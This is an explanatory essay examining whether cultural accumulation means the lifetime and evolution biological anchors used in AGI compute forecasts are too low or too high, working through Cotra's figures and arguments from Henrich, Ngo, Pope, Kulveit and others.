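# How cultural accumulation changes evolution-based and lifetime-based estimates of the compute needed for AGI

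## What do the two biological anchors count, and what does the cultural view say they leave out?

A biological anchor is an amount of computation that occurs in nature and that forecasters use as a starting point for estimating the computation needed to train an artificial intelligence. The estimates are usually for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do everything a person can, about as well. Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication, and the rate per second in FLOP/s. The totals are so large that forecasters compare them by orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten, and write 1e24 for a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

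Two anchors are near the ends of the usual range of compute estimates. The lifetime anchor is the computation that one human brain performs between birth and about age 32, roughly 1e24 FLOP. The evolution anchor is the computation that all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans, roughly 1e41 FLOP. Both are estimates of what it took to make a human mind, and they differ by 17 orders of magnitude.

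Neither anchor counts inherited knowledge. A 32-year-old engineer speaks a language, reads, uses decimal numbers and knows some calculus. Almost none of this came from genes or unaided thought. The engineer learned it from other people, who passed on what earlier generations had worked out. This build-up of knowledge and skill across generations is called cultural accumulation, and some anthropologists hold that it explains better than raw brainpower why humans do so much that other apes don't. If they are right, the lifetime estimate may be too low, because it omits the thinking of everyone who discovered what the engineer later learned. The evolution estimate may be too high, because some of the abilities it attributes to genes may have come from culture.

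### Where the figures come from

Most forecasters who quote these numbers take them from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which tried to estimate the computation needed to train a "transformative" AI with the methods of the day. Ajeya Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI. The report uses transformative AI in place of AGI and defines it as AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Cotra explained this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She had in mind a single trained model that people would copy and use everywhere, and that might be somewhat less capable overall than a human worker. She released the report as a draft and warned in the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the particular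 estimates were "very much in flux".

The idea of measuring computers against brains is much older. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the human retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) arrived at about 1e14 instructions per second. Cotra recalled to Filan that Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil reasoned similarly. They estimated the brain's computing power, followed the falling price of computing, and expected AGI once that much power was cheap. Such forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought them too early because they counted the compute needed to run a mind but underestimated the compute needed to find the right program. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had already considered that search in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), where they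 asked how much computing a rerun of evolution would need. They warned that Earth's history may understate the difficulty, because any creature able to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence did evolve, no matter how many other planets it failed to evolve on. Cotra's own central date, in the 2050s, now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the dates now under discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

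### The lifetime sum

The lifetime figure is the brain's computing rate multiplied by the time it takes to grow up. A human brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and each fires about once a second. If one firing is equivalent to between one and ten FLOP, the whole brain runs at around 1e15 FLOP/s. Neurons also compute internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this changes the total only if a neuron's internal computation takes more than a thousand times as many FLOP as a synapse's firing.

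Cotra took the estimate from a report by a colleague, Joe Carlsmith, which is on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Carlsmith found it plausible that somewhere between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain can do, but asked readers not to put too much confidence in the numbers.

For the time, Cotra used a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as the stretch from infancy to an intelligent person's peak productivity. Then:

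1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Counting from conception would not materially change the lifetime estimate, but using Carlsmith's range would widen it to between 1e22 and 1e26.

The lifetime anchor counts the compute one brain uses to learn between birth and death, excluding what its genes supply. This includes the compute an engineer's brain uses to follow calculus lessons, which is far less than the compute needed to invent calculus.

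### The evolution sum

For evolution Cotra needed a length of time and the amount of brain computation going on at a typical moment. Virtually all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to the point where animals split from their nearest relatives, about 600 million years ago. That is a little under 2e16 seconds, which she rounded to 1e16. (At another point in the report she speaks of a billion years, and to Filan she said 1.2 billion. A factor of two hardly matters in a sum like this one.)

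The amount going on at any moment is harder, and here the estimate rests on worms. Nematodes are a phylum of mostly tiny worms, and the best-known species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses. At roughly one operation per synapse per second, a nematode performs about 1e4 FLOP/s. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any time. Taking the middle of that range:

1e21 nematodes × 1e4 FLOP/s each = 1e25 FLOP/s

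1e25 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

The evolution anchor's estimate comes mostly from animals with tiny nervous systems, such as nematodes, and humans add very little to it. A human brain does about 1e11 times as much computation as a nematode's, but there are also about 1e11 nematodes for every living person, so the two populations do similar amounts of computation today. Cotra's figure for all seven billion people alive in 2020 is 7e24 FLOP/s, just under the nematodes' 1e25. But for almost all of the 600 million years the anchor covers, there were no people, and for most of human prehistory there were few, while the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. A whole century at the 2020 population adds about 2e34 FLOP, which is less than a millionth of the anchor's total.

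The evolution sum counts animal brains, so it includes those of the people who invented farming and writing. But their contribution is too small to change the rounded total. Nearly all of the 1e41 comes from the brain activity of small animals that did not teach each other anything.

Cotra said she had not investigated these inputs very thoroughly. Living nematodes stand in for human ancestors whose numbers nobody knows, and the population estimate alone spans a factor of a hundred. The gap of 17 orders of magnitude between the two anchors is less sensitive than either anchor to errors in the conversion from synapses to FLOP. Both anchors use roughly the same conversion, so an error in it would move them together and leave the gap about the same.

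Cotra explained the wide gap to Filan by saying that the two figures assume different things about what AI researchers will have to do. If researchers could simply write down the program by which a baby's brain develops and learns, they would only need enough compute to run it to adulthood, which is the lifetime figure. If they had no idea how to write it and had to find it by a search as laborious as natural selection, they would first need the compute for evolution, and the childhood would add a trivial amount. On this reading, the gap is the compute it took to find the genes. Natural selection is a very wasteful method of search, and we need not assume that engineers would be equally wasteful.

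### What Cotra did with the two figures

Cotra did not use 1e24 as it stood. If the lifetime is the right starting point, she argued, an AI of 2020 would still need considerably more computation than a child does, for four reasons:

- Machines already learn from far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, a large language model of 2020, went through 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-made text. At human reading speed that is about 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had about 10,000 lifetimes of play, and OpenAI Five, which plays Dota, had about 200.
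- Size costs twice. Cotra expected a transformative model to run at about ten times the brain's rate. A larger model also needs more data, so a tenfold increase in size raises the cost of training about a hundredfold.
- Human inventions compare badly with their natural counterparts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had looked into this briefly and found that they tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in operation, and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought that training a model resembles manufacture more than operation.
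- Babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, about the structure of languages, and about objects having edges. Researchers would have to build these in by trial and error, or the model would have to spend computation catching up.

For these reasons, she raised the figure about a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", to a median of 1e27 FLOP. She gave the distribution a very wide spread, with a long tail toward higher values. She then set the probability of anything below 1e23 FLOP to zero, because training AlphaStar had taken about that much and the economy had not changed. She also reduced the probability between 1e23 and 1e27, by less at higher values, arguing that companies would probably have bought a transformative model already if it cost so little. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and pushed the median to about 1e28.

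None of the four reasons concerns culture. The last comes closest because it concerns the expectations a child has before any learning starts, but those come through the genes. The first involves a great deal of human-written text, which Cotra counted as seconds of reading, without considering the effort it took humanity to acquire the knowledge in it. Cotra attributed the thousandfold allowance to the inefficiency of machines and to built-in expectations, so a forecaster who wants to add a term for culturally inherited knowledge can't assume that the allowance already includes it.

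She left the evolution estimate at a median of 1e41, with a long tail toward lower values. She thought it was possible to search more efficiently than natural selection did, because survival in the wild is a noisy test of ability and because animal populations, whose size depends on how many animals a habitat can support, were probably much larger than an efficient search requires. But she might also have undercounted by ignoring the forerunners of neurons, or the work of simulating the DNA of very simple ancestors. She admitted that leaving the number alone was an easy fudge to make up for this possible undercount, and said she had spent the least time on the evolution hypothesis. The considerations she raised in both directions concern biology or search, and don't include what people learned from each other after they had evolved.

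Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis a weight of 5% and the evolution hypothesis 10%. Most of the rest went to estimates in between, chiefly three that scale neural networks up to about the size of a brain. These three differ in horizon length, which is how much experience must pass before one can tell whether a change to the model improved it. She gave the lifetime anchor a low weight because of the markets argument and because machines need many more examples than people do. She doubted the evolution anchor because it might be too high. By her count, AlphaStar's training amounts to less than a second of evolutionary history, which ought to have made it about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals, yet it plays StarCraft well. She thought it about 90% likely that evolution's total compute, or less, would be enough.

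All of these estimates assume 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms achieve more with each operation. Forecasters who account for this use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for algorithmic progress.

The two anchors have only 15% of the weight between them, so moving either one by a few orders of magnitude would change Cotra's median date only modestly. They are more useful as limits. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, argued that the whole method works best this way. He expected that by 2100 it would be affordable to match the computation of all animals in history, and said he would be significantly surprised if transformative AI had still not arrived by then. His argument depends on the 1e41 estimate of that computation being generous. Similarly, a lifetime's computation can serve as a floor only if it includes everything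 that goes into a capable adult.

### The cultural view

The best-known case that it doesn't is the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans outdo other apes mainly because they learn from one another, and that individuals cut off from their group's knowledge are not especially good at solving the problems of survival. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* gives the standard example of marooned European explorers, who regularly starved in places where foragers had thrived for thousands of years. The explorers had brains as large as the foragers' and strong reasons to use them, but they lacked the local knowledge and could not rebuild it in the time they had.

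One of Henrich's examples shows why they couldn't. Bitter cassava, a root crop of the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape it, grate it, wash it, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. A cook who follows this procedure may not know what most of the steps are for. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a sensible person experimenting at home would stop there. The remaining poison causes harm over years, so a victim is unlikely to trace it to a skipped step. When Portuguese traders carried the plant to Africa without the procedure, chronic poisoning followed in some places and persisted for centuries.

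Henrich explains such recipes as the product of an evolutionary process that acts on knowledge instead of genes. People copy selectively, favouring those who seem successful or healthy. They make small changes, some of them by mistake, and combine what they learned from different teachers. The next generation then selects among the results. Over many rounds this produces practices that no individual could have devised in a lifetime, often without anyone understanding them. Henrich thinks human ancestors began accumulating knowledge this way well over a million years ago, and that doing so changed their bodies. Once there was useful know-how to acquire, natural selection favoured brains that were better at acquiring it, and better learners accumulated more know-how. In *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution*, Cowen similarly introduced Henrich's view as the claim that social learning, with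 its influence on biological evolution, is what sets humans apart.

The evidence from starving explorers is uncontrolled, but Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) ran a controlled comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same long battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and working out which tool would reach a prize. Others were social, such as copying a solution that an adult had demonstrated, following a gaze, and reading what someone was trying to do. In explaining the design, Tomasello and Moll (2010) reasoned that if people simply had more general computing power, the children should have outperformed the apes by a similar margin on all the tests.

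On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got about 59%. On the social tests, the children scored about 74%, and the two ape species scored between 33% and 36%. So children of this age reason about objects no better than chimpanzees, but they are already far better at the skills needed to learn from others.

Frans de Waal and three other primatologists objected in a letter to *Science*, *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008), that the children faced a member of their own species with a parent close by, while the apes faced a human through a barrier. That would lower the apes' scores on the social tests in particular, but it is less clear that it could account for a two-to-one gap. The children's age is a more important limitation for the anchors. A child of two and a half has years of brain growth ahead, so equal scores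 on the physical tests at that age are weak evidence about adults. The results support the claim that humans have a special gift for social learning, but they don't measure how much of an adult's ability comes from it.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, gives individual reasoning much more credit than Henrich does. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he argued that humans evolved to live by working out causes and effects. Plants and animals defend themselves with shells, poisons and speed, which take many generations to improve, while a person can think of a trap or an antidote within a lifetime. Language and cooperation evolved alongside this ability, because know-how is worth more to people who can trade it. Pinker accepts that knowledge accumulates but disagrees with Henrich about how. He thinks a clever tool is usually the work of somebody who understood the problem, while Henrich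 thinks it often results from copying and filtering that nobody understood. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich responded in *The Cultural Niche* (2011), using the Arctic as their main example. They argued that no newcomer could invent the clothing, lamps and snow houses used there in time to survive.

Cassava is hard to fit into Pinker's account, and a hunter inferring an animal's movements from a few tracks is hard to explain if individuals mostly copy. The explorers' deaths show that a few people can't reconstruct a way of life in one season. Pinker could accept that, so the deaths seem to settle less than Henrich's readers sometimes suppose. For estimates of AGI compute, the question is how much compute it would take to produce the inherited knowledge again. A capable enough reasoner might recover much of it quickly if most of it came from insight. But if it came from blind filtering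 over many generations, the only quick way to get it may be to learn it from those who already have it.

### Dividing up adult ability

Henrich and Pinker could both accept a rough division of an adult's abilities into what genes supply, what other people pass on, and what the person works out alone, though they would disagree about how much belongs in each category. When someone measures an odd-shaped field, for example, a rough sense of quantity and the capacity to learn a language come from genes. The numerals, the unit of length and the rule for the area of a triangle come from teachers. The person may work out alone that this field splits into two triangles and a rectangle.

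| Source of the ability | In the evolution anchor | In the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | The whole cost of the search that produced them | Free, apart from Cotra's allowance for built-in expectations |
| Other people | No entry of its own; the brains of past people vanish in the total | The cost of learning it, without the cost of discovering it |
| The person's own thinking | No entry of its own | The full cost |

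The missing quantity, in the middle row, can be called the compute behind culture. It is the brain computation of all the people whose lives produced the knowledge now passed on. This can be much larger than the computation a learner needs to take in that knowledge. For example, people took generations to develop the cassava recipe, which a learner can pick up in an afternoon.

The rows partly depend on each other, so nobody can estimate the compute for each row separately and add up the results. A person's own ideas mostly recombine inherited ones, and the surveyor of the odd-shaped field would have had little to think about without the triangle rule. Genes and culture also overlap. On Henrich's account, people have smaller teeth and shorter guts than other apes because their ancestors learned to cook, and their long childhood makes sense only where there are adults worth learning from.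 So the evolutionary computation, 1e41 FLOP if that estimate is right, produced an animal that depends on teachers.

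## Does cultural accumulation make the evolution anchor too high?

Humans learn some of their abilities from other people, so evolution may have had less to achieve than the evolution anchor implies. A forecaster could lower the estimate in several ways. One is to exclude the human part of evolutionary history, on the grounds that culture produced the important advances in that period. Another is to argue that evolution only had to produce an animal that learns well from others, which may be easier to find than one that reasons well alone. Because most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, a forecaster could also argue that a process that kept this learning would need far less computation.

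### Subtracting the human lineage

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. If culture explains the whole gap in ability between the two species, a forecaster could lower the evolution anchor by subtracting the brain computation of every human ancestor since the separation. This assumption is stronger than Henrich's claim, since he thinks that genes also changed to make people better learners, but it makes the best case for the subtraction.

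Six million years is about 2e14 seconds. The earliest of these ancestors presumably had brains of about a chimpanzee's size, a third of ours, which would run at roughly 3e14 FLOP/s on Cotra's conversion. The latest had ours, at 1e15. The population is a guess. An assumption of between 100,000 and a million individuals alive at a typical moment seems reasonable for a large ape, and living apes offer a rough check. A comment on *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, puts the number of chimpanzees today at 100,000 to 300,000, with similar numbers for gorillas and orangutans. The low and high ends then come to:

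2e14 seconds × 1e5 individuals × 3e14 FLOP/s = 6e33 FLOP

2e14 seconds × 1e6 individuals × 1e15 FLOP/s = 2e35 FLOP

The human lineage performed between about 1e34 and 2e35 FLOP. Even the high end is two millionths of the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP, so subtracting it barely changes the anchor.

The population guess would have to be very wrong to change this. If today's eight billion people had been alive for the entire six million years, their brains would have done about 1.6e39 FLOP, which is still under 2% of the anchor. Reaching 10% would take 50 billion people over the same period. Even removing the brain activity of all animals since the separation, including worms, would lower the anchor by only about 2%. Removing the last ten million years of it would lower the anchor by 3%. Ahuja and Schmidt mention that longer period in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors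 Report* because the researcher Ege Erdil has argued that all the abilities relevant to general intelligence appeared within it.

The subtraction fails because the anchor adds up nervous system activity over evolutionary history, and humans contributed very little of it. This isn't evidence against the cultural view, because if genes alone had made the difference between humans and chimpanzees, it would have taken at most the same 2e35 FLOP.

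### A lower target

The idea that evolution only had to produce a good social learner is harder to dismiss. Its best-known form comes from a debate about how abruptly AI will improve, in which some people cited the step from ape to human as a precedent for a sudden leap. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated recently, yet only humans have cities and science.

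Paul Christiano replied that chimpanzee evolution was mostly not selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so it would not be surprising if some simple change made a chimpanzee far better at them. Natural selection cannot favor skills because they will matter many generations later. It also works mainly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know, even when the group benefits enormously.

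Christiano was writing about the pace of AI progress, but his point also applies to the evolution anchor. If selection for cultural ability was weak or absent for most of the 600 million years, much of the 1e41 FLOP went toward selecting for other things. A search that rewarded cultural ability throughout might have finished much sooner.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument and divided the skills behind human intelligence into general cognitive ones such as memory and abstraction, social ones such as reading emotions, and cultural ones such as language, imitation and teaching. He thought chimpanzees were fairly good at the general and social skills but seriously lacked the cultural ones. No animal besides humans has even a rudimentary language, including parrots, which form words easily. Ngo gave rough odds on the main explanation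 for this.

Ngo put 45% on the explanation closest to Christiano's, that selection never acted directly on cultural skills. These skills would have been hard to evolve because talking is useless without a listener, listeners have to worry about deception, and a speaker who shares something true and useful may get nothing in return. Ngo had doubts about this explanation because animals have evolved altruism despite similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives. But he kept his odds fairly high because he could also imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection. If selection didn't act directly on these skills, a search designed to reward them could need less compute than evolution did, and the 1e41 estimate is too high.

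Ngo gave another 40% to the possibility that advanced cultural skills are not much use to an animal without roughly human levels of the other skills. He cited work by Lewis and Laland which suggests that the value of culture rises very quickly as copying becomes more accurate. When the chance of copying a skill correctly goes from 90% to 95%, the skill lasts about twice as long before somebody gets it wrong. An animal that copies badly gains little from slightly better teaching. If so, a search would have to develop memory, attention and the other skills first, and rewarding culture from the beginning would save little compute.

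Ngo assigned the remaining 15% probability to the explanation that cultural skills are too complex for less capable species to acquire. Human infants learn language easily, perhaps because of a great deal of earlier evolution. This explanation therefore also requires the earlier steps to happen. By Ngo's odds, which he called very rough, the explanation that would lower the anchor is slightly less likely than not.

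He also gave even odds that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture. One commenter replying to Ngo's question thought the answer was obviously yes, because humans evolved, so such changes must have existed unless one extremely lucky mutation altered dozens of things at once.

The commenter is probably right, but these changes are simple only for someone who already has a chimpanzee. Ngo's breeding programme makes the difference easy to see. Take 100,000 chimpanzees and 3,000 years, which is about 1e11 seconds:

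1e11 seconds × 1e5 chimpanzees × 3e14 FLOP/s = 3e30 FLOP

That is more than ten orders of magnitude below the anchor. The programme is imaginary and may not work, but if it did, it would need so little compute only because the breeder starts with chimpanzees. Under the evolution hypothesis, as Cotra describes it, AI developers start from something like a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons. They also have to get from there to the equivalent of a chimpanzee, and that stage accounts for nearly all of the 1e41 FLOP.

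Cotra also had a reason to think that a social learner depends heavily on its evolutionary history. Bees, mice, octopuses and crows can all learn things their ancestors never encountered, and dogs can learn over several months to guide the blind or herd sheep. Her best guess was that natural selection had been improving animals' ability to learn for hundreds of millions of generations. Those improvements would include the layout of the brain, the way it directs attention, the course of childhood development and the rules by which synapses change. Machines had nothing comparable in 2020. Although GPT-3 was trained on a large amount of text, it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language.

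A child who learns to prepare cassava from a few demonstrations is using this kind of efficient learning. If Cotra is right about where it came from, then a good social learner is most of what evolution had to produce, so making that the target doesn't lower it much.

Her examples could also support a more hopeful reading. The last common ancestor of octopuses and crows lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system at best. If the two lineages developed flexible learning independently, it may be fairly easy to find. A well-designed search might then need much less computation than evolution used, though nobody has shown how much less.

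Henrich holds that learning ability and culture grew together. If he is right, a search for a human-like learner might need a population that has something to teach while the search is running. This makes the target harder to specify but adds little to the compute estimate, since the brains of the entire human lineage account for at most 2e35 FLOP.

Cotra's estimate is proportional to both time and population. To lower the anchor noticeably, say by three orders of magnitude, a better-aimed search would have to achieve in 600,000 years what took evolution 600 million, or do it with a thousandth as many animals, or combine smaller savings of both kinds. This is conceivable, and Cotra already expected some savings from smaller populations and from a less noisy test of ability than survival in the wild. But selecting directly for social learning is one way of making the test less noisy, so a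 forecaster who has already lowered the anchor for noise would count some of the same saving twice by lowering it again for culture.

### Learning that dies with the animal

The argument about lost learning comes from *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI systems suddenly become capable in many fields at once and the methods for keeping them safe stop working. People who expect one often point to the rise of humans as a precedent. Pope thinks that rise had a cause that AI training does not share.

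In most species, he argues, animals learn throughout their lives, and when they die everything they learned is lost. Only a slight shift in the species' genes reaches the next generation. Humans also pass on some of the learning itself. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, another version of the essay, estimates how much faster this is. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, meaning two small changes to what it has learned, and that a generation lasts 20 years:

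2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

If only one in 10,000 brain updates enters shared knowledge, culture gains about 120,000 updates per generation. Natural selection makes roughly one update to the genes in that time, so culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope considers this estimate conservative, because a single brain update probably captures more information than a generation of selection does.

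Dividing 1e41 by 100,000, which Pope does not do, would give the compute evolution needed without the waste (1e36) only if lessons passed between individuals could replace genetic changes. Over most of evolutionary history they couldn't, because genes had to build the nervous systems that do the learning. A nematode that somehow passed on everything it had learned would have given its offspring very little, and nematode-sized animals account for most of the anchor. Brain updates and rounds of selection may also differ in size. A brain update might slightly improve a guess about where a ball will land, while a round of selection acts on the traits of a whole species.

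A small formula shows what the answer depends on. Let *f* be the share of the evolutionary computation that passing on knowledge could have replaced, and let the replacement be 100,000 times cheaper. Then the remaining cost is:

1e41 × [(1 − *f*) + *f*/100,000] FLOP

If *f* is 50%, the compute estimate falls only to 5e40. At 90% it is about 1e40, and at 99% about 1e39. It reaches 1e36 only if *f* is 100%, which would mean that culture could have done everything, starting with the first neurons. Raising the speed of culture from 100,000 to a million times that of genes hardly changes the other results. In computing, this relation is called Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The estimate therefore depends far more on *f* than on the speed of culture, but Pope's arithmetic gives only the speed.

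Pope also gives reasons to doubt the evolution hypothesis's assumption that developers will search about as inefficiently as natural selection did. In evolution, each animal goes through billions of steps of learning, then the design changes slightly and nearly everything learned is lost. Developers in 2023 put most of their computation into one large training run and kept the result. OpenAI planned the GPT-4 run with trial models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Researchers have tried nested arrangements a little more like evolution's, in which an outer process searches for a good learner and an inner process does the learning. In one well-known method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process. This suggests that 1e41 is a high estimate, though for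 reasons that don't involve culture.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, Kulveit disputes the biological claim that a generation's learning is simply lost, calling it somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals influence their offspring in many ways besides genes: parents teach, the young imitate them, mothers affect their young through conditions in the womb and pass on useful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. Because so many lineages get around the genetic bottleneck, Kulveit doubts that evolution left such a large and easy gain unused for so long.

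Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, and he takes them as a sign that monkeys already had a high-capacity channel for copying. This is suggestive at best, because a neuron that responds to the sight of an action doesn't show that the monkey can learn the action by watching. One reader objected that without symbolic language, none of Kulveit's channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit agreed that symbolic language could have made a sudden difference, but he considers it a new kind of code rather than a higher-capacity channel for the same lessons.

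This distinction is central to his alternative. He thinks culture was a second evolutionary search, running on many brains at once and outliving all of them. It worked faster than genetic evolution and found fire, language and the division of labour. To show how this differs from Pope's account, he imagines a world in which reciting a certain 128-bit string casts a spell that makes an animal 50% fitter. Its inhabitants lacked the right string, even though they may have had ample capacity to pass on 128 bits for ages.

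The archaeological record gives Kulveit some support. As another reader noted, modern humans appeared around 300,000 years ago but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, then independently in several places. People could teach their children for all of that time, so the ability to pass on learning can't be the whole explanation. Population size, climate, or an invention that made others possible may also have mattered. Kulveit adds that human genes have been evolving alongside culture for about 10,000 generations, which makes it hard to infer from people alive today what started the process. Pope himself wrote in an earlier essay, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, that we don't know exactly which selection pressure made humans so intelligent.

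If Kulveit is right, there is less waste to remove from the evolution anchor, because animals were already passing on much of what was worth passing on. If human abilities took off because a second search happened to begin, someone rerunning evolution would need that search to begin again. The second search would take little computation, since it took place in human brains. But nobody knows how likely it is to begin, so the need for it could as easily be a reason to raise the estimate as to lower it.

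### Revisions that have nothing to do with culture

Other objections to the anchor have moved it much further than the human lineage could. Some start from energy. Erdil, as described by Ahuja and Schmidt, treated the whole Earth as a computer powered by the Sun, with 4e24 joules available each year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit, and at that limit this energy would allow about 1e47 erasures a year. Erdil then reduced the number because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution, and the Earth is warmer than the deep-space temperature he had started from. His final estimate was 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years.

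Ahuja and Schmidt kept the energy budget but replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a person. They compared the computation a brain does with the energy in the food a person eats, and assumed that the average joule reaching the Earth yields less computation than a joule of human food. This gave an upper bound of about 2e40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure. Counting only the energy used by the brain raised the bound to 6e40. Their best guesses were much lower, about 2e37 and 9e37.

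Ahuja and Schmidt worked on this part-time for two months and released it as an unpolished draft. They warned that converting sunlight into FLOP might be fundamentally flawed. The upper bounds are close enough to 1e41 to be mildly reassuring about Cotra's estimate, though the two calculations are not fully independent because they rely on similar guesses about the brain. The best guesses would change the estimate much more if they held up, but they depend on several inputs that could each be wrong by orders of magnitude.

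Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, gives a reason to think the anchor is too low. He is willing to accept Cotra's count of brain activity, but he points out that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the environment that neurons respond to, where animals feed, flee and mate. The anchor doesn't include the compute for that simulation.

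The size of this omission depends on how detailed the surroundings must be. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the compute for two of Sempere's examples, each run for a billion years. The hardware for the video game Minecraft would take about 5e27 FLOP, and a supercomputer simulation of the atmosphere would take about 4e29. Both are negligible beside Cotra's 1e41. But a Minecraft world is built for a few players, while Cotra's estimate assumes 1e21 animals alive at once, each with a nervous system running at 1e4 FLOP/s. If each animal's surroundings took ten times as much computation as its nervous system, the total would rise to about 1e42. At the extreme, a blogger who considered simulating living things and their environment atom by atom arrived at 1e60. Ahuja and Schmidt gave up on narrowing the range after about 20 hours of trying.

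| Revision | Resulting figure, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Remove the brains of the human lineage | 1e41, less 2e35 at most |
| Remove all animal brains since humans and chimpanzees separated | About 9.8e40 |
| Energy budget at human efficiency, upper bounds (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2e40 to 6e40 |
| Energy budget at human efficiency, best guesses (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2e37 to 9e37 |
| Energy budget with the Landauer limit, adjusted (Erdil) | 1e45 |
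| Add surroundings at ten times the cost of each nervous system | About 1e42 |
| Simulate every atom | 1e60 |

Some of these figures are estimates of different quantities. The energy estimates concern how much computation evolution did. Sempere's objection and the argument for a lower target concern how much computation people would need to run something like evolution on a computer, which depends on what a developer would have to include. Evolution could have done 1e41 FLOP even if a rerun would need a thousandth of that, or a thousand times more.

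### How far the figure can come down

The argument for a lower target is the only cultural argument for lowering the anchor. Natural selection did not select for cultural ability for most of the period, whereas developers who want a good social learner can reward social learning from the start. But Cotra's point about efficient learning limits the reduction, because a machine that learns well from others still needs most of what makes a mouse or a crow learn well. The argument therefore supports giving more probability to values below 1e41, but it doesn't supply a new central value.

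Within Cotra's own framework, cutting the evolution anchor by more than about three orders of magnitude would seem odd, because it would fall below her neural-network estimate with the longest horizon length. That estimate has a median of about 1e38 FLOP and assumes ordinary training methods, whereas the evolution hypothesis assumes worse methods, no better than natural selection. Cotra thought the more pessimistic hypothesis shouldn't have the lower figure, which was one of her reasons for leaving the anchor at 1e41 FLOP. This argument concerns consistency between her hypotheses and is not direct evidence about evolution, so someone who rejects the neural-network estimates can ignore it.

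The lower target matters more when the anchor is used as an upper limit. Cotra left a 10% chance that even evolution's computation would not be enough, and said closer to 25% would be defensible. There is reason to stay near 10%, or go below it, if evolution spent most of its computation on things other than social learning, and reason to go higher if a rerun of evolution would need a detailed world with teachers in it.

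## Is the lifetime anchor too low, and by how much?

Whether 1e24 FLOP is too low depends on what a forecaster expects that compute to produce. It might be a single competent mind trained on what people already know, that same knowledge worked out by machines that start with none of it, or new knowledge that machines add to what people have given them. The compute needed for these could differ by as much as 11 orders of magnitude.

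### Training a mind that inherits the culture

The lifetime anchor includes the compute a person uses to learn calculus, but not the compute humanity used to invent it. If developers give a machine the same textbooks, it doesn't have to invent calculus either, so counting the invention for the machine but not for the child would be inconsistent. Cultural inheritance alone therefore gives no reason to raise the lifetime estimate for a machine that receives the culture. Cotra's thousandfold allowance may still be right for reasons unrelated to culture.

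An AI developer doesn't have to repeat the thinking that went into inventing things like calculus, as long as the results are available.

Cultural inheritance limits what the lifetime figure is evidence for. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that there is a fairly simple, undiscovered "core of intelligence" whose discovery would make AI far more powerful and efficient, and it cites the human brain as the existence proof. Human adults prove that about 1e24 FLOP can be enough for a learner who has teachers, books and a working society, but no adult has shown what the same computation achieves without them.

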